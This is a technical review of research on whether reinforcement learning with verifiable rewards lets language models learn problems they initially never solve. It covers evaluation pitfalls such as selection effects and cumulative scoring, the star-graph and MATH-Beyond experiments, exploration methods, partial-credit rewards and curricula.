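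The same check ruled out most of the apparent discoveries in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026). Yang compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, using eight attempts per problem, and examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. About five (3.5%) still counted as discoveries after Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

Yang's overall measure also subtracts the base model's score on problems where the trained model failed every attempt. This correction suits an ordinary benchmark, where either model can do better by luck. It can't work on a cold-start set if it uses the base model's original attempts, because the selection removed every problem the base model solved in them.

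### Cumulative scores

Training logs make another error easy. In each epoch, or pass through the training problems, the model makes new attempts at every problem. If a problem counts as solved once any rollout has ever succeeded, the total can only rise. For a model that never learns and has a success rate of 2% on every problem, eight attempts per epoch give:

| Epochs | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" so far | Actual accuracy |
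|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15% | 2% |
| 5 | 40 | 55% | 2% |
| 10 | 80 | 80% | 2% |

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cumulative score of this kind. The method uses no answer key and rewards answers that agree with the model's other answers to the same problem. On 3,795 problems where the model's first eight attempts were all wrong, cumulative pass@8 rose to about 65% during training. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model eventually solved many problems it had initially failed. But the table shows that an unchanged model could produce a similar curve, and they don't report how many of these problems the base model would solve with the same total number of attempts.

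Their average-accuracy figure is better evidence of learning. Cumulative accuracy over eight attempts reached about 49%, and occasional lucky answers can't raise an average that far. The unchanged model in the table would average 2%, or about 11% if the log kept each problem's best epoch. The model therefore probably became much more reliable on many of these problems. It's still unclear whether it learned to solve new ones. A problem that fails eight times can have a success rate of up to 31%, so training may only have sharpened an existing ability, for example by raising the success rate from 5% to 50%.

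The counting method can change the result of a single experiment by a factor of almost fifty. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked 265 held-out problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. They tested six versions of the model from different points in training, again with 256 attempts per problem.

| What counts as newly solved | Problems | Share of the 265 |
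|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer from any of the six versions | 134 | 50.6% |
| At least one correct answer from the final version | 38 | 14.3% |
| At least five correct answers from the final version | 3 | 1.1% |

If training left a problem's success rate unchanged, each correct answer would be equally likely to fall in the earlier or the later sample of 256. The chance that all c correct answers fall in the later sample would then be roughly (1/2)^c, or 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five. Most of the 38 problems had too few correct answers to rule out luck. Even the three strongest cases are not conclusive, because the researchers tested hundreds of problems and a few could pass a 3% threshold by chance.

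### Filtering old problems or generating new ones

Evaluators can filter existing problems for ones that the base model fails, as MATH-Beyond does, or write a program that generates new problems. Filtering keeps the test close to the mathematics that people want models to do, but it makes the selection effect unavoidable and may leave few problems. After 1,408 attempts, Xu and colleagues had only ten AIME problems that the untrained model had never solved. Distillation improved five and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A filtered set also goes out of date, because a stronger base model may solve many of the problems.

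Generators can supply as many problems as the evaluator needs. *RLVE* (2025) describes the usual design. One program fills a text template with random values, another checks the answer, and a whole number d sets the difficulty. In a sorting task, for example, a larger d makes the list longer. Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 100 generators with adjustable difficulty, covering subjects such as algebra, geometry, logic, graph theory and common games. Similar collections include SynLogic and Enigmata, and *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators for problems with images. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes the generators. *ReSyn* also notes that a checking program can accept any valid solution, whereas an answer key may list only one.

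For a cold-start test, an evaluator can raise the difficulty d until the base model stops succeeding and then generate new problems at that level. The base model may have failed some of the earlier problems by bad luck, but the new problems played no part in choosing the level, so if the model fails them too, that failure is a fair measurement.

Easier levels can show that the training works. Without that check, a programming error could look like a failure to explore. Prakash and Buvanesh used small star graphs for this check before moving to large ones on which the model started at zero. They also chose a puzzle that needs very little outside knowledge, so that a missing fact or theorem could not explain a failure. A good test needs evidence that the model can learn the hard level by some method, since any algorithm would fail on an impossible task.

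### Controls

A fresh base sample protects against the selection effect, but a model can also appear to start at zero because of the way the evaluator runs the test. The main controls are:

- **Token limits.** Both models need the same limit, and it has to be high enough for them to finish. Yang counts a problem as unsolved only if the model finished every attempt and got them all wrong. On a set of problems where the trained models did better with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they were right 68% of the time and their starting models 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. A fixed limit can also hurt the trained model if its answers become longer, so evaluators should report how many answers from each model were cut off. In the study by Xu and colleagues, distillation raised that share from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made the most effective method look like the most destructive.
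- **Prompts and temperature.** The comparison should use the same settings for both models, and the base model's zero should survive reasonable changes to them. When Zhang and colleagues began the base model's answers with "Alright", the share of the 120 AIME problems it solved within 16 attempts rose from 30% to 35%. Six fewer problems would then have qualified as unsolved.
- **Chance-level scores.** Guessing must be very unlikely to succeed, even over all the attempts together. A task that asks for 20 different numbers in order has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible answers, so blind guessing is not a concern.
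- **Format failures.** Evaluators should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If training teaches a base model only to use the required format and pick one of 20 permitted answers at random, its score rises from zero to 5% without any improvement in reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a response if any boxed expression in it was correct, which raised the base model's score on every benchmark. That rule has a drawback, because a response with several boxes gets several guesses.
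- **Held-out instances.** The final test should use problems that were not in the training set, since a model can memorize an answer after finding it once. Generating new problems is not enough if the generator has only a few possible outputs, so evaluators should also check for duplicates. Xu and colleagues compared both problem identifiers and the text itself.

### Objections to starting from zero

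Practical training rarely starts from zero on every problem. Developers usually include problems the model can already solve sometimes, and they can train it on written solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Prakash and Buvanesh excluded that option so that they could study the barrier on its own. If an algorithm fails in such an experiment, it could not produce its own first success, but ordinary RLVR, with a mixture of problems, might still learn to solve new ones.

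This objection applies to the training set more than to the test. An evaluator can train a model on an ordinary mixture of problems and still report a separate score for held-out problems on which it scored zero before training. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary problem sets can contain many problems that the model fails repeatedly, so this separate score is relevant to practice.

The concern that synthetic tasks may not resemble mathematics is harder to answer. Many generated puzzles become harder by requiring more steps of the same kind, whereas a difficult problem in mathematics or science may require choosing the right approach first. Yang's results suggest this difference matters. Five starting models were right on 85–91% of the MATH-500 answers they finished, but on only 21–56% of the physics answers they finished, where they first had to decide which principle and which effects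 mattered. A model that learns to carry out a longer search might not learn to choose the right approach.

The difference could also make synthetic tasks underestimate what RLVR can do in mathematics. Pretraining data contain a lot of mathematics, so a model may have more related knowledge to build on there than in an artificial puzzle. Synthetic tasks are therefore good for testing whether an algorithm can learn from a zero start under controlled conditions, but they are weak evidence about how much new mathematics RLVR teaches. Filtered problems are better evidence about that, provided enough of them remain after filtering.

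Whether the base model starts from zero also depends on the number of attempts, the prompt and the model chosen. Prakash and Buvanesh note that graphs too hard for their 1.5-billion-parameter model may be easier for another one, though bigger models would probably also fail on still larger graphs. A sceptic can call every success sharpening, on the grounds that no correct answer starts with a probability of exactly zero, and no finite number of failed attempts can refute that. But if raising a success rate from one in a trillion to one in two counts as sharpening, the claim that "RLVR only sharpens" no longer implies a practical limit on what training can achieve.

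## Do exploration methods work when training starts from zero?

In most tests so far, exploration methods have done no better than ordinary RLVR on problems the model never solves, because nearly all of them need at least one success to work with. The clearest case is an October 2025 experiment in which Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on a puzzle that the base model never solved. The model earned no reward with any of the four, but it learned to solve the puzzle through ordinary training once they added easier versions. Results in mathematics are mostly similar, though the starting success rate there is rarely exactly zero.

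### The star-graph puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan devised the puzzle in 2024. A star graph has a centre and several branches that never meet, and the task is to write out the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. The model sees only a jumbled list of connections between numbered points. Prakash and Buvanesh print this small example:

81,252  97,124  285,182  97,285  97,81  124,199

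The path has to start at 97 and end at 252. Drawn out, the graph looks like this:

```
        81 --- 252  (destination)
       /
(start) 97 --- 124 --- 199
       \
        285 --- 182
```

The answer is 97, 81, 252. The first step is the hard part, as *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also points out, because three connections lead away from 97 and none looks better than the others until the model has followed it to the end. After that step, each point has only one way onward. Transformers struggle to give the path directly, but they can find it by writing out a search, following one branch and going back if it ends in the wrong place.

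The example is a three-by-three graph, which has three branches, each a path of three points including the shared centre. It has six connections, compared with 90 in a ten-by-ten graph.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with groups of five rollouts and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Each run was limited to 1,000 updates or 24 hours on four H100 GPUs, whichever came first. All four methods learned the task on three-by-three graphs, where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time. On ten-by-ten graphs, their success rate stayed at zero, both in training and on held-out graphs.

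This zero is better supported than most because ordinary training doesn't change the model if it never earns a reward, so every rollout in the run is another sample from the base model. If the batch size of 32 refers to graphs and the run completed all 1,000 updates, the base model failed 160,000 times, which puts its success rate on such graphs below about 0.002%.

A model that picked one of the ten branches at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so choosing the wrong branch can't fully explain the base model's lower success rate. The model must also have been unable to follow a long branch through a list of 90 connections without making a mistake.

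### Why each method failed

Dr. GRPO, the simplified version of GRPO, served as the control. It has no special means of exploring, so its failure was expected.

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to find out which steps of an answer helped. It cuts a rollout into steps and samples several new endings from the points just before and just after each step. The step's advantage is

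(share of endings that succeed after the step) − (share that succeed before it)

VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the share of sampled endings that succeed. With three endings at each point, a step that raises the number of successes from one to two has an advantage of +1/3. Researchers call this kind of reward dense because each step gets its own score, but all the scores come from the same check of the final answer. On three-by-three graphs, VinePPO learned in fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. On ten-by-ten graphs, every ending failed, so every advantage was zero, and sampling more endings did not help.

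Rewarding Progress, by Setlur and colleagues, uses the same subtraction but takes the endings from a second model, called the prover. It then multiplies the result by 5 in this experiment and adds it to the rollout's ordinary advantage. The standard prover is the starting model given four attempts instead of one, and it never solved a ten-by-ten graph either.

Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried two better provers. One, trained only on five-by-five graphs, solved about 65% of ten-by-ten graphs and gave a non-zero advantage on about 50% of steps. The other, trained on both sizes, solved about 85% and gave a non-zero advantage on about 60% of steps. The model still never learned the task, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too different from the model they were scoring. A capable prover can finish from a point where the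 weaker model would fail, so its success doesn't show that the weaker model took a useful step.

Noise may also have contributed. If a prover succeeds 65% of the time whatever the last step was, two separate estimates, each based on three endings, will still differ about two-thirds of the time. Non-zero advantages on half the steps could therefore contain little information about which steps were good. Even if the method had worked, it would not have discovered how to solve the puzzle, since both provers could already solve it.

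The fourth method, best-of-N-aware training, comes from Chow and colleagues. It rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, in the hope that the attempts will become more varied. If f is the model's probability of failing a problem, the method weights the two kinds of answer as follows:

| | Weight | With N = 8 and f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, made more likely | N f^(N−1) / (1 − f^N) | about 97 |
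| Wrong answers, made less likely | N (1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N) | about 7 |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a very large effect. When there are no successes, only the second weight matters, and it pushes the model away from everything it writes without pushing it toward any particular alternative. Prakash and Buvanesh limited the weights to 3, but the method still failed.

They then tried the method on five-by-five graphs, which Dr. GRPO learns without help. The answers became longer and broke down into repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty early in training prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero. The method did worse than Dr. GRPO alone, which suggests that instability was a problem in addition to the lack of rewards.

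Sampling the extra endings also made each update take about five times as long in VinePPO and Rewarding Progress. Prakash and Buvanesh trained these two methods for about five times as long as the other two, in case learning started late.

### Adding easier graphs

After changes to the algorithm had failed, Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by changing the training data. They returned to Dr. GRPO and trained on equal mixtures of ten-by-ten and smaller graphs.

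| Graphs added to the ten-by-ten ones | Average training reward | Did the model learn ten-by-ten graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Two branches, paths of five points | Levelled off near 0.5 | No |
| Five branches, paths of two points | Levelled off near 0.5 | No |
| Five branches, paths of five points | Not stated | Yes, about 85% solved |
| All three smaller kinds | Reached 1.0 | Yes |

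A model earns a reward of 0.5 by solving every small graph and no large one. In those two mixtures, the model learned shortcuts that work only on the small graphs. The last row is the most useful in practice, because it's hard to know in advance which easier problems will help. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty.

It's debatable whether this counts as exploration. Most of the ability came from practice on smaller graphs, since training on five-by-five graphs alone brought the model to about 65% on the large ones. Adding the large graphs to the training raised that by only about 20 points.

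The mixed runs fit the definition of exploration, but the model did not have to invent a new approach for the large graphs. It could already earn some rewards on the small graphs, so it could learn there to follow a branch, back out and try the next. For the large graphs, it had to carry out the same routine for longer. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that such skills make the search easier because the model in effect chooses among a few routines instead of a vast number of token sequences. Someone who thinks RLVR only sharpens existing abilities could reply that it sharpened the routine on small graphs and that the routine then generalized. Both descriptions fit the results, and either way the model could solve problems it could not solve before.

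The comparison between algorithms and data is also uneven. The three special methods were trained only on ten-by-ten graphs, while Dr. GRPO was also trained on easier ones. The experiment shows that the three methods could not produce a first success. VinePPO sped up learning on three-by-three graphs, but the experiment didn't test whether any of the three would do the same on a mixture where easier graphs supplied some successes.

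The experiment covers one small model and one puzzle. Prakash and Buvanesh used the developers' code for VinePPO, but wrote their own versions of several other methods that had no official code. Some of the instability could come from those versions. The experiment also doesn't test whether the results carry over to mathematics or programming.

### MATH-Beyond

MATH-Beyond applies the same idea to competition mathematics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They started with 53,682 problems from two public training sets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, and narrowed them down in four steps:

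1. They kept self-contained problems with whole-number answers, which left 34,515.
2. They removed the problems that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest.
3. They kept problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two stronger models, reproduced the listed answer. After a check for overlap with standard benchmarks, 184 remained.
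4. They gave 21 models 1,024 attempts at each problem. At least one model failed 181 of the problems, and all eleven base models failed 41.

The last step took most of the effort, and the whole project used more than 20,000 GPU hours. Each base model has its own test, made up of the 99 to 158 problems it failed.

The problems are not especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their difficulty, with a median of 4 out of 10. One of the 41 problems that no base model solved is to find the digits that make the subtraction PURPLE − COMET = TEAM correct.

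Step 3 guards against wrong answer keys, which would make a problem look unsolvable. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also had to guard against bad checkers. If a model first writes 20 and then corrects itself to 25, some common checkers grade only the first answer and mark the model wrong. Their set of 41 problems still has flaws. The ten they print include the same question twice, with difficulty ratings of 6.0 and 4.5. Another, which none of the 21 models solved, is an estimation problem, but only the exact answer, 1,416,528, counts as correct.

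They then took the problems each starting model had failed and counted how many its trained version could solve in 1,024 attempts. They report only these gains, but the losses can be calculated from their totals. For example, Skywork-OR1-7B solved 21 of the 99 problems its starting model had failed, which leaves 78. It failed 103 problems in all, so the other 25 must be problems its starting model could solve.

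| Trained model | Training | Failed by starting model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | RLVR | 115 | 9 | 31 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | RLVR | 115 | 11 | 38 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 6 | 33 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RLVR | 99 | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 13 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues call Skywork's 21% more promising than the other RLVR results. They suggest that its developers encouraged exploration by using a higher temperature and controlling how random its token choices were. Skywork's gains and losses are close enough to equal that they could be luck, which weakens that interpretation. The benchmark's main score can't separate luck from expansion because it counts every later success as expansion, although the instructions for users begin with a fresh sample from the base model.

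The three smaller RLVR models each lost more than three times as many problems as they gained. DeepScaleR gained only six, even though it had probably trained on some of the benchmark problems, part of which come from the training set its developers released.

The distilled models gained far more than they lost, so the benchmark can detect expansion. However, their training differed from RLVR in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

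### Exploration bonuses on hard mathematics

MATH-Beyond tests finished models, which differ in many ways besides exploration. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested exploration methods more directly. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, and trained the model on 256 of them. They compared ordinary GRPO with three changes to it:

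- **An entropy bonus.** Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so this bonus rewards less predictable choices.
- **A higher clipping limit.** This lets the probability of rare tokens in correct answers rise faster.
- **A pass@k objective.** This rewards the model when at least one of k attempts succeeds.

None of the three methods made more problems solvable than ordinary GRPO did, and with the first two, entropy grew out of control. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so it still updates the model when every answer fails. But it only makes the text more random, and random text almost never contains a solution. The bonus is hard to control even in ordinary training. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, entropy fell on mathematics problems alone but grew excessively on a mixture of mathematics and code,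 with the same bonus strength.

Qu and colleagues attribute the failure of the higher clipping limit to large updates on rare correct answers. These answers often contain words such as "Wait" or "maybe", after which the model could continue in many ways. A large update makes these words more common without making the rest of the solution much more likely, so the model changes direction more often and more randomly.

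The pass@k objective fails for a different reason. It also rewards wrong answers, which protects variety when successes are common but weakens the contrast between the rare success and the failures on a hard problem. In a group of n rollouts, each correct one gets a reward of k/n. Each wrong one gets k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 other rollouts, picked at random from the group, include a correct one. With eight rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 4, the correct rollout gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.21. With k = 8, all eight would get the same reward. If all eight fail, every reward is zero whatever k is. In the experiment, raising k lowered both pass@1 and the number of solvable problems.

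However, the researchers later measured starting success rates slightly above zero on these problems. All figures in the table are percentages, and the hard problems are the ones used for training.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
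| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |

The starting model had failed each hard problem 128 times, but it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts in the later test. Its average success rate was 0.57%, so even 32 rollouts per step would produce about 180 correct answers over 1,000 steps if the model learned nothing. Ordinary GRPO therefore had successes to learn from, and its pass@16 rose to 32.9%. Some of that gain may come from memorized answers, since these are the training problems. The exploration methods had a better chance here than on the star graphs, but they still did not beat ordinary GRPO.

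Adding easy problems made things worse, the opposite of the star-graph result. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency for training to keep improving on problems that already earn rewards while progress on the others stalls. In a small experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a closely related one interfered much less. How closely the easy and hard problems were related may therefore explain why the two results differ. The same routine solves five-by-five and ten-by-ten graphs, but the easy mathematics problems were chosen for their success rate of about 30%, and many may have had little in common with the hard ones. The model may also have practiced less on the hard problems. With a fixed batch size, they would get half of the rollouts in the equal mixture and only about a fifth when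 there were 1,000 easy problems.

The last column shows that an ordinary benchmark can rank these runs badly. The run with 1,000 easy problems has the highest AIME score of the three but by far the lowest pass@1 on the hard problems.

### Most exploration methods face an easier test

A novelty bonus for any unusual answer gives the model something to learn from even if every answer is wrong. But Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that this made training unstable, because the model could get the bonus by writing new kinds of nonsense. They therefore give the bonus only to correct answers, as does *ExTra* (2026), so the model gets no bonus on problems it never solves.

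ProGRPO, from *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It gives more weight to answers the model is less confident in, but turns this weighting off when every rollout in a group fails. These methods could still help indirectly if more varied answers to problems the model can solve teach it skills it can use elsewhere. Only a test on initially unsolved problems would show whether this happens.

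Exploration methods mainly address the loss of variety that RLVR causes. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this loss with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. The model could still complete many of the missing solutions but no longer started them. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation to the model from late in training, its success rate on solutions with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Restoring variety can recover solutions like these, but a model that starts from zero has none to recover.

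Few papers test an exploration method on problems that the starting model can't solve. Of nine papers from June 2025 to October 2026 that try such methods, two, one by Prakash and Buvanesh and one by Qu and colleagues, test them on a set of problems the starting model had failed. A third, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), identifies three newly solved problems after training. The other six, including *Magistral*, rely on ordinary benchmarks for their main results. These nine papers are only a sample of a large literature, so the exact proportion means little.

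The evaluations in the other papers also use fairly few attempts. *ExTra* reports pass@16, Li and colleagues report pass@32, Punjwani and Goldblum go up to 64 attempts, and *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) goes up to 128. In Li and colleagues' results, the pass@32 gain from ProGRPO depended heavily on the starting model. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, ProGRPO raised the pass@32 of Qwen2.5-7B from 57.1% to 68.5%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 54.7%. With DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProGRPO raised pass@1 by 12 points but pass@32 by only one, from 77.3% to 78.3%.

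*FG-ExPO* (2026) argues that a method that expands what a model can do should raise pass@32 by more than pass@1. Its method beat GRPO by 0.46 points at pass@1 and 2.16 points at pass@32 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But sharpening can produce the same pattern. If training raises pass@1 on a problem from 1% to 3%, pass@32 rises from 27.5% to 62.3%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training.

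*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* provides the most favourable evidence for an exploration method. Its method, MaxRL, aims to maximize the logarithm of the success rate, which gives hard problems more weight than ordinary RLVR does. After 1,000 steps of training from Qwen3-4B-Base, the MaxRL model solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three that neither did. Its 15 correct answers to those three problems also had high perplexity under both other models. But the three problems were chosen because only the MaxRL model had solved them, so some of the difference may be luck.

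## What does let a model learn from a zero start?

If every rollout fails, the pass/fail reward provides no learning signal, so the signal has to come from another source. Prakash and Buvanesh used easier star graphs. Other researchers have used partial credit, worked solutions, final answers, and advice from a stronger model. These sources differ in how much of the solution the model still has to find itself.

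### Partial credit

The clearest success comes from programming puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called DELTA, whose main puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game. Robots carrying strips of coloured tape enter a factory, and the player has to accept or reject each robot according to its tape. The factory has only two kinds of machine. A puller removes the first colour on the tape and chooses the robot's path based on that colour, and a painter adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with a small programming language they invented, so the model could not have seen programs in it during pretraining.

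In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed these puzzles in all 128 attempts. In one of its failed programs, the factory rejects a robot as soon as one colour doesn't fit, so it would reject a tape with a stray red before the right sequence. The program also leaves out the keywords that declare each machine.

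A checker can score a program by the share of tests it passes instead of only by whether it passes them all. This dense reward produces a signal even when no program is fully correct. If four programs pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten tests, their average reward is 0.4, so the best has an advantage of +0.2 and the worst −0.2, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles, drawing 768 programs per step, and compared three reward schemes.

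| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct |
| Share of tests passed, then pass/fail | Below 1% fully correct for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit was not enough because a program can score well without being close to correct. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is the right answer. The pass/fail reward gives such programs no credit, but the model can learn from it only if some attempts succeed, and the warm-up made successes just common enough for that.

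Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for when a network generalizes abruptly after a long period without visible progress. They interpret it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But steady growth could produce a similar curve. A success rate that starts at one in 10,000 has to double about 13 times to approach 100%, and it stays below 1% for the first half of those doublings. The model also had some successes to learn from during the flat period. At one success in 10,000, it would write a correct program about once every 13 steps, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of nearly 4.

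This is the best case so far for exploration as defined here. The model learned to write correct programs without being shown any, though it had almost never written one before. If the base model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, the pooled upper bound on its success rate is about 0.023%. At that rate, ordinary GRPO would sample a correct program about every six steps, so its lack of progress is better evidence of a near-zero start than the failed attempts are. Nemotron-14B went through the same flat period and sudden rise on HAS, so the result is not limited to one model.

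Two changes shortened the flat period. Putting up to three earlier successes back into a puzzle's group made the rise start sooner, but the model then improved more slowly. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the rise start sooner, but training became less stable. Even with that feedback, the model often stuck to its wrong program.

The warm-up did not work on a harder family called PREPEND, where the factory has to put given colours at the front of the tape. Painters can only add to the end, so the program has to paint the new colours and then move the whole original tape behind them, one colour at a time. The share of tests passed rose a little, then levelled off, and no program passed all the tests. Partial credit helps only if programs that earn more of it are also closer to a full solution.

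Sun and colleagues used another task to test how far learned skills carry over. In it, the model writes a Python program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. They trained the model for 300 steps on 6,000 basic scenes, each with one complication, such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls. The model could already solve some of these, so a pass/fail reward was enough.

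| Test scenes | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Two complications at once | 60–70% |
| Perfectly periodic paths | Near zero |

The result for combined complications is the most impressive, because the model could solve almost none of those scenes before training. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the structure of code, because a program can often handle two complications by combining the code for each. The trained model's programs probably relied on features of the training scenes, since a fully general simulator would also get the periodic paths right. The model did not start from zero on this task, so these results don't show that a skill learned from a zero start transfers equally well.

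### Easier problems

Sun and colleagues also tried to teach the model HAS without partial credit, by training it on easier puzzles first. The model began with three basic families and then trained on one of two intermediate families that were about equally difficult. In REGEX, the factory accepts tapes that match a repeating pattern. In COMPR, it reads the tape as a binary number and accepts it if the number is large enough. The model learned HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its success rate on HAS stayed low after training on COMPR.

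The likely reason is that REGEX and HAS both require the factory to recognize a pattern as it reads the tape, while COMPR requires arithmetic. That explanation came after the result and rests on a single pair of families, but it fits the star-graph results, where easy versions that allowed a shortcut didn't help. It also means that a good curriculum contains some knowledge of the solution, since someone who picks REGEX over COMPR because HAS is a pattern-matching task has already worked out what kind of method to use.

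A model might be able to write its own easier problems. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (November 2026) prompts a model for three easier problems related to one it can't solve, and later shows it worked solutions to them before it tries the original again. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined which easier problems, or "stepping stones," helped most on 100 hard competition problems. Most of the best ones kept the question and made its numbers smaller or simplified its conditions. Very few taught a technique that the harder problem needed. Smaller numbers help when working through a small case reveals the method, but not every hard problem has such a case.

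*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* combines a curriculum with a small amount of distillation. Each of its three rounds has three stages:

1. The current model gets 256 attempts at each training problem, repeated with three random seeds. The number of attempts before the first success decides whether a problem counts as easy, medium, hard, "frontier" (33 to 256 attempts) or "beyond" (no success).
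2. A teacher model writes full solutions to between 20 and 43 frontier and beyond problems, and the model trains on them in the ordinary supervised way.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of difficulties, chosen so that enough problems still produce both passes and failures.

The paper applies this to five models and tests them with 256 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems, in total, that the base models had left unsolved. The totals imply that the trained models failed on only 38 problems that the base models had solved. The gains outnumber the losses by too much to be luck, so the training seems to have really expanded what the models can solve in 256 attempts.

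However, the gain may be smaller than reported. One of the five base models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scores only 15.2% on MATH-500 in one attempt, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% for a much smaller DeepSeek distilled model. The paper gives no token limit, and if the limit was low, training could have made a problem "solvable" just by shortening the answers. The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 86 problems unsolved, but the model's pass@256 scores imply 53.

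Even if the gain is real, the experiment can't show how much of it came from reinforcement learning. The paper compares the full method only with the base model and ordinary RLVR, so the teacher's solutions, of which each model saw between 60 and 103, could account for most of the difference. On the training problems, repeating the cycle seems to have helped Qwen3-8B more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of beyond problems fell from 113 to 41 in the first round and then stayed about the same. For Qwen3-8B, it kept falling, from 88 to 71, then 58, then 48.

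### The first steps of a solution

A model given a full solution has little left to find, but a trainer can show it only the beginning and let it write the rest. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured how much this helps. From 2,000 competition problems, they picked the 147 that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts, and had the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 write a solution to each, divided into steps. They then put part of that solution in the prompt.

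| Share of the steps shown | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

With a quarter of the solution in the prompt, a third of these problems had at least one success in a typical training group. Even with every step in the prompt, the small model failed on about one problem in seven, partly because the teacher had got 11 of the 147 wrong.

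Zhu and Han trained on 128 of the problems and withdrew the help gradually. Their method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum, sets a ceiling on how many solution steps it may show for each problem. Each time a problem comes up, the method shows a random number of steps between zero and the ceiling. If that number is below the ceiling and at least half of the eight rollouts succeed, the ceiling drops to that number. It never rises again. For a nine-step solution, the chance of practice without help starts at one in ten and is one in four if the ceiling drops to three. An earlier method, AdaBack, gives more help again after failures, and its share of practice without help stopped growing at about 40%.

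Qu and colleagues use a simpler method, POPE. They take a short opening from a solution by a person or another trusted source, and train the model on each hard problem both with and without it. When they include the opening, they prompt the model to build on it. They never train the model to imitate the solution, because they found that this limits later gains from reinforcement learning.

Practice from the middle of a solution may help a model that later has to start from the beginning. Qu and colleagues argue that a model given the opening often goes back over it as it reasons, so its text in these guided rollouts comes to resemble what it might write on its own. Guided practice can also make the later steps routine, much as training on easier problems can. If the model then reaches the halfway point without help in 1% of attempts and finishes half of those, about 4% of groups of eight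 attempts will contain a success. But if the model never reaches the halfway point on its own, practising the second half doesn't help.

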